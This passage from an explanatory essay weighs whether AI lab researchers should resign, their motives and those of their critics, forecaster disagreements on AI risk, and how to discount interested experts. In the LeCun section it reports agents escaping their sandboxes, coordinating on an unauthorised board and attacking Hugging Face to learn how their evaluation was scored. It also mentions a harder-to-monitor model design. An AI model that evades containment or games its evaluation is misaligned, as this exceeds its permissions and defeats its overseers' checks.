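Lena could check the replaceability argument by applying it to credit as well as blame. If she won a prize for a new training method, she probably wouldn't return it on the grounds that another team would have found the method a year later. She is using a double standard if she believes her work is decisive when it does good but makes no difference when it does harm. It also matters when she first gave a reason. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that nobody cited competition with China when OpenAI began, so its founders can't have started it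 for that reason, although it might still be a good reason to continue.

### Bengio's call to leave

Bengio published his open letter on 8 October 2026, a month after Coxon resigned. He says he isn't judging people who stay, and he grants that they have "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect governments to regulate AI in time. He also says researchers who leave have somewhere to go, because Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

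He rejects the argument that one company or country has to win because the others would behave worse. His reason is that none of them is ready to build AI safely, but this doesn't quite answer the argument, since some could still be more dangerous than others. To refute it, he would have to show that the differences between them are too small to matter, or that trying to win makes everyone less safe.

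Alexander published his essay three weeks later as a reply to such calls in general. He uses "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", for the view that careful companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that their worried employees should quit regardless of what jobs they hold. He fears this would do little to make a global pause more likely and would ruin the fallback plan, in which careful labs use their lead for safety research.

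His conclusion depends heavily on how likely the fallback plan is to work. Suppose a global pause would always work, and a wave of resignations raises the chance of one from 10% to 12% but reduces the fallback's chance of success by a tenth. If the fallback would otherwise succeed 60% of the time, the resignations lower humanity's overall chance from 64% to about 60%. If it would otherwise succeed only 10% of the time, they raise the overall chance from 19% to about 20%. Alexander thinks a really good version of the fallback would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told him he found such confidence "extremely wild".

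Mowshowitz, who reproduces that exchange in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that the fallback plan would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped. But he isn't convinced that a few more resignations would harm it, and he thinks they clearly help raise the alarm. He also rejects outright the idea that doing something evil is fine if someone else would do it otherwise.

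Whether a researcher should quit or stay depends partly on the work they do. The fallback plan needs good safety teams, so a safety researcher who quits may weaken it. Lena can't justify staying in the same way unless she has reason to think that her lab is more careful than its rivals and will use its lead to work on safety.

### Acting together

Employees can also try to change the race without leaving. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They warned that once AI automates AI research, its abilities might grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

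The letter's signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz admires this, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomes the letter but criticises the same feature, arguing that a pause button appeals mainly because nobody could object to it. The number of signatures therefore shows that many employees want the option of slowing down, but not how many would use it.

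In September, after Coxon had resigned, companies made more specific promises, including to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of leaking information about experiments with a model design that is harder to monitor. Astral Codex Ten says the accusations are probably false and cites the case as one reason for employees to organise.

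Researchers wouldn't need a formal union to act together. American labour law protects two or more workers who do so over their working conditions, which could include whistleblower protection and the size of safety teams. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to use the less monitorable design because Anthropic might use it first. Employees at both companies could agree to strike if either one adopted it, and then neither company would have to fear that the other would use it first. Astral Codex Ten concedes that such a deal might be only borderline legal, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still use the design.

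Such an agreement would also help show whether the race is a researcher's real reason for staying or an excuse. Lena could sign a confidential promise to stop a certain kind of work, which would take effect only if 500 researchers at rival labs signed it too. If she stays only because of the race, she has little reason not to sign. If she refuses, she may have another reason for staying, or she may not trust the other 500 to keep their word.

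## Can the same explanation be turned on those who warn?

Suppose Lena refused to sign and admitted that she stays for the money. We would learn about her motives, but not whether her models are dangerous. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of how someone came to hold it.

A researcher's motives affect how far we should trust her word. If she would have called her models safe whatever the tests showed, hearing her say so should make us neither more nor less worried.

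The same explanation applies to people who warn about AI, because they have motives too. A researcher who predicts disaster may get on television. Marcus (2026) says in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that people who warn of extinction have raised perhaps close to a billion dollars. Many belong to a community that shares their fears. Someone who has staked her reputation on predicting disaster would be embarrassed if the danger turned out to be small. She may also like to feel important. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* wrote that AI safety researchers, if they are right, may be "THE most important people in history".

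Explanations like these are too easy to reverse. A chief executive who says that AI is safe can be accused of protecting his revenue, and one who says that it could kill everyone can be accused of advertising how powerful his product is. Slightly reworded, the same accusation would fit scientists who warn about climate change or nuclear war.

Critics who think the warnings are wrong disagree about whose interests they serve. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks they make the labs richer, because investors respond by putting in billions more. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quotes LeCun calling them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, suspects that companies planning to list on the stock market want the warnings as an excuse for missing their targets, he says in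 an interview by Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. All three could be partly right, since a warning might excite investors and frighten customers. One could check whether investment rises after prominent warnings, but such warnings often follow impressive new models, which attract money anyway.

The motives may not be equally strong on both sides. Many people who warn about AI are enthusiastic about technology and would be delighted to learn that AI was safe. Bengio wrote in 2023 that it was horrible even to entertain thoughts about AI's dangers, and that some days he wished he could brush them away. But nobody has measured which side's wishes distort its judgement more.

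### LeCun's reasons

LeCun told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about recent incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. He said the agents did exactly what they were asked to do, and blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, for being "leaky and horribly designed".

LeCun also has technical reasons for his confidence. The French article *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* contrasts them with Dario Amodei's views. He thinks language models don't understand the world well enough to reach human-level intelligence. People want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and he sees no reason for a machine to acquire this wish just by becoming intelligent. He expects future systems to pursue goals that people give them, within guardrails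 that people design.

LeCun may be right that language models lack understanding, but his new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" meant to supply it, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. If LeCun succeeds, this reason for calm will disappear, and safety will depend on the other two.

Russell's argument about the off switch applies to the point about domination, because a machine could have a reason to protect itself without wanting to rule. Whether real systems will protect themselves is partly an empirical question.

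Guardrails are a serious engineering proposal. If a system considers only plans that satisfy its constraints, it can't choose a plan that it recognises as breaking them. A constraint against spending more than $100 without permission is easy to write, but one against misleading a customer is much harder, because somebody has to define "misleading" and the system has to predict what the customer will believe. Wiener pointed out the same difficulty in 1960.

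LeCun's account of the Hugging Face incident is also less reassuring than he suggests. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly meant to learn how the evaluation was being scored. The agents were doing what they had been asked only in the sense that they were working on their task, and people who worry about loss of control fear this kind of behaviour. Better sandboxes might have prevented the attack. But if many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, as LeCun says, that is a reason to worry about what they will build next.

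LeCun has interests of his own. Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an Argentine opinion column, points out that he competes with the companies he criticises. LeCun also questions other people's motives, saying that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push" and that effective altruists at the labs suffer from paranoia. Forlini mentions a Financial Times report that staff at several labs and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. This suggests their fear is sincere, though fear can also make people overestimate a danger. LeCun seems to accept that Amodei is sincere too, since according to Perfil he called him "honest" as well as delusional.

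### Other objections on the merits

Jordan finds none of the steps in Hinton's argument for superintelligence credible. As he summarises it, Hinton thinks we have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce this in silicon, make as many copies as we like, and combine what they all learn. Jordan may be right about the brain, but neural networks have improved without a complete theory of it. Combining what copies have learned is already routine, because companies train one model on many computers at once and merge the results. Bengio points out that spoken language carries about 39 bits a second, while computers can exchange what they know many orders of magnitude faster. None of this proves that the result would be superintelligence.

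Marcus objects to a later step. He says that even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he has never seen a sophisticated attempt at an explanation. A common answer is that you can expect a chess champion to beat you without knowing which moves she will make. But a chess player starts with the same pieces as her opponent, while a machine would have to obtain the means to kill eight billion people scattered across the world. Marcus's objection is stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

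Jordan sees "a certain cynicism" in the resignations. Marcus accepts that people at the labs believe what they say, but doubts that they know much about war or politics. His criticism is fair, because training language models doesn't teach people how governments and armies would respond to a threat. It also applies to computer scientists who are sure that society would cope.

### The risk that warnings may hide

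Some critics accuse those who warn about extinction of avoiding a different risk. An essay in the British magazine Prospect in October 2026 argues that the AI industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. Warnings of extinction fit this myth because they suggest that only a genius could build something so dangerous. The essay quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks journalists listen with awe to people in the industry, whether they promise salvation or predict doom, and ignore critics or label them "sceptics".

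Prospect lists harms that don't depend on superintelligence, including low-quality AI text and images filling the internet, the use of other people's work without permission, lost jobs, the energy data centres consume, and the hidden harm to the people who prepare training data. Its largest concern is the power a few companies are gaining over society. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in the essay that regulation built around "a future fantasy" would neglect the technology we already have.

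Lena might easily fall into this kind of avoidance. She may find it more flattering to think she is helping to decide humanity's fate than to learn that her company's product gives bad advice to people applying for benefits. She could check the product's advice this week, and any problem she found might be her fault. She could also spend years worrying sincerely about extinction without ever checking that advice.

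A claim can flatter the people who make it and still be true. In 1945, physicists who said they had built a weapon that could destroy cities were describing their own extraordinary power, and they were right. Prospect says the real argument against the warnings is about how people frame them and has little to do with probabilities. Better framing might get a hearing for people journalists ignore, but we can't learn from it whether engineers will be able to control a more capable machine.

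The claim about distraction is easier to test, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Legislators may be different, because they have time for only a few bills. The two concerns also sometimes call for the same remedy. For example, independent inspectors with access to a company's models could look for discrimination as well as dangerous abilities.

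### Warnings that cost something

Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon all gave up money or a job to warn about AI, which few people would do if they only wanted to help their employers or enrich themselves. Jordan says that young people who resign only claim to be giving up money, because they already have their stock options. He is partly right about Coxon, who kept his equity in OpenAI.

Someone who gives up a fortune could still gain attention and a sense of virtue. Sacrifice is good evidence that a person means what she says, but weak evidence that she is correct. Charles Laughead lost his job over his beliefs, but the flying saucer he expected never came.

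### Sceptics and worriers spend eight weeks together

If sceptics were calm mainly because they had avoided the arguments, studying those arguments should worry them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in April and May 2023, as described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject. The institute found them partly through the funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

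The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and most of them questioned specialists on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These are the groups' median answers:

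| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
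| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Here "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The arguments changed participants' views very little. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of the growing response from governments and the public.

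Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the concerned could each summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of their disagreement. Both groups expected powerful AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinction of many species after humans arrived. The concerned also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

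The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers might bring the groups together by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

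Most of the sceptics had no career in AI to protect, yet they gave far lower estimates than the typical AI researcher does in surveys. So a person can reach a very low estimate after weeks of study without any of the motives Bengio describes. The sceptics may have had other attachments, such as to the cautious methods that had made them successful. Both groups also said they would take it seriously if their own peers changed their minds. This could be loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would assume their peers had learned something new.

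The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so it is not very surprising that they kept disagreeing. Scholars who work with opponents don't always change their minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of people who had tried such collaboration, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% that it was complicated.

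The sceptical forecasters have also made mistakes about AI. The project followed a larger tournament in 2022, whose 169 participants included superforecasters and experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to distrust the sceptics' dates, but rapid progress doesn't by itself make AI deadly.

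### Weighing an interested expert

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much to discount an expert with a stake in the answer. To use invented numbers, suppose you think a new AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. An unbiased but fallible expert reassures you in 20% of dangerous cases and 80% of safe ones. An expert with shares in the company reassures you in 70% of dangerous cases and 95% of safe ones. In all other cases, each expert warns you.

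The chance of danger after the interested expert's reassurance is

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.14 / 0.90, or about 16%.

It may be easier to picture 1,000 systems, of which 200 are dangerous:

| What you hear | Dangerous systems | Safe systems | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert reassures | 40 | 640 | 6% |
| Unbiased expert warns | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Interested expert reassures | 140 | 760 | 16% |
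| Interested expert warns | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The biased expert's reassurance is much weaker evidence than the unbiased expert's, but it should still slightly lower our estimate of the danger. It would be evidence of danger only if she reassured people more often when a system was dangerous than when it was safe, as someone organising a cover-up might. Her warning is stronger evidence than the unbiased expert's, because she so rarely gives one when nothing is wrong.

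The calculation works the same way for someone who gains from alarm. If she warns in 95% of dangerous cases and 70% of safe ones, her warning raises the probability of danger only from 20% to about 25%, but if she tells you not to worry, it falls to 4%.

It is often unclear whether an expert's warning hurts or helps their employer. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warns of extinction, he hurts the company if LeCun is right about marketing and helps it if Marcus is right about investors. If you thought the two equally likely, a warning from such a person would raise your estimate of the danger in this example from 20% to about 29%.

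Repeating a claim adds less evidence than it seems to. A second interested expert who had examined the system independently and also called it safe would lower the estimated danger from 16% to about 12%, but if she were only repeating the first expert, the estimate would stay at 16%. A hundred employees who rely on the same internal tests may therefore provide little more evidence than one, and so may a hundred worried people who have read the same book.

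The starting figure of 20% is the weakest part of the example. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that estimates of AI risk mostly reflect ignorance, which a single probability describes badly. If a six-sided die has a star on one side and may or may not have stars on three others, the chance of rolling a star could be anything from one in six to four in six. A range of starting points would be more honest for AI too. The interested expert's reassurance would lower a 5% chance of danger to about 4%, and a 50% chance to about 42%, so two people who started with those estimates would still disagree widely after listening to her.
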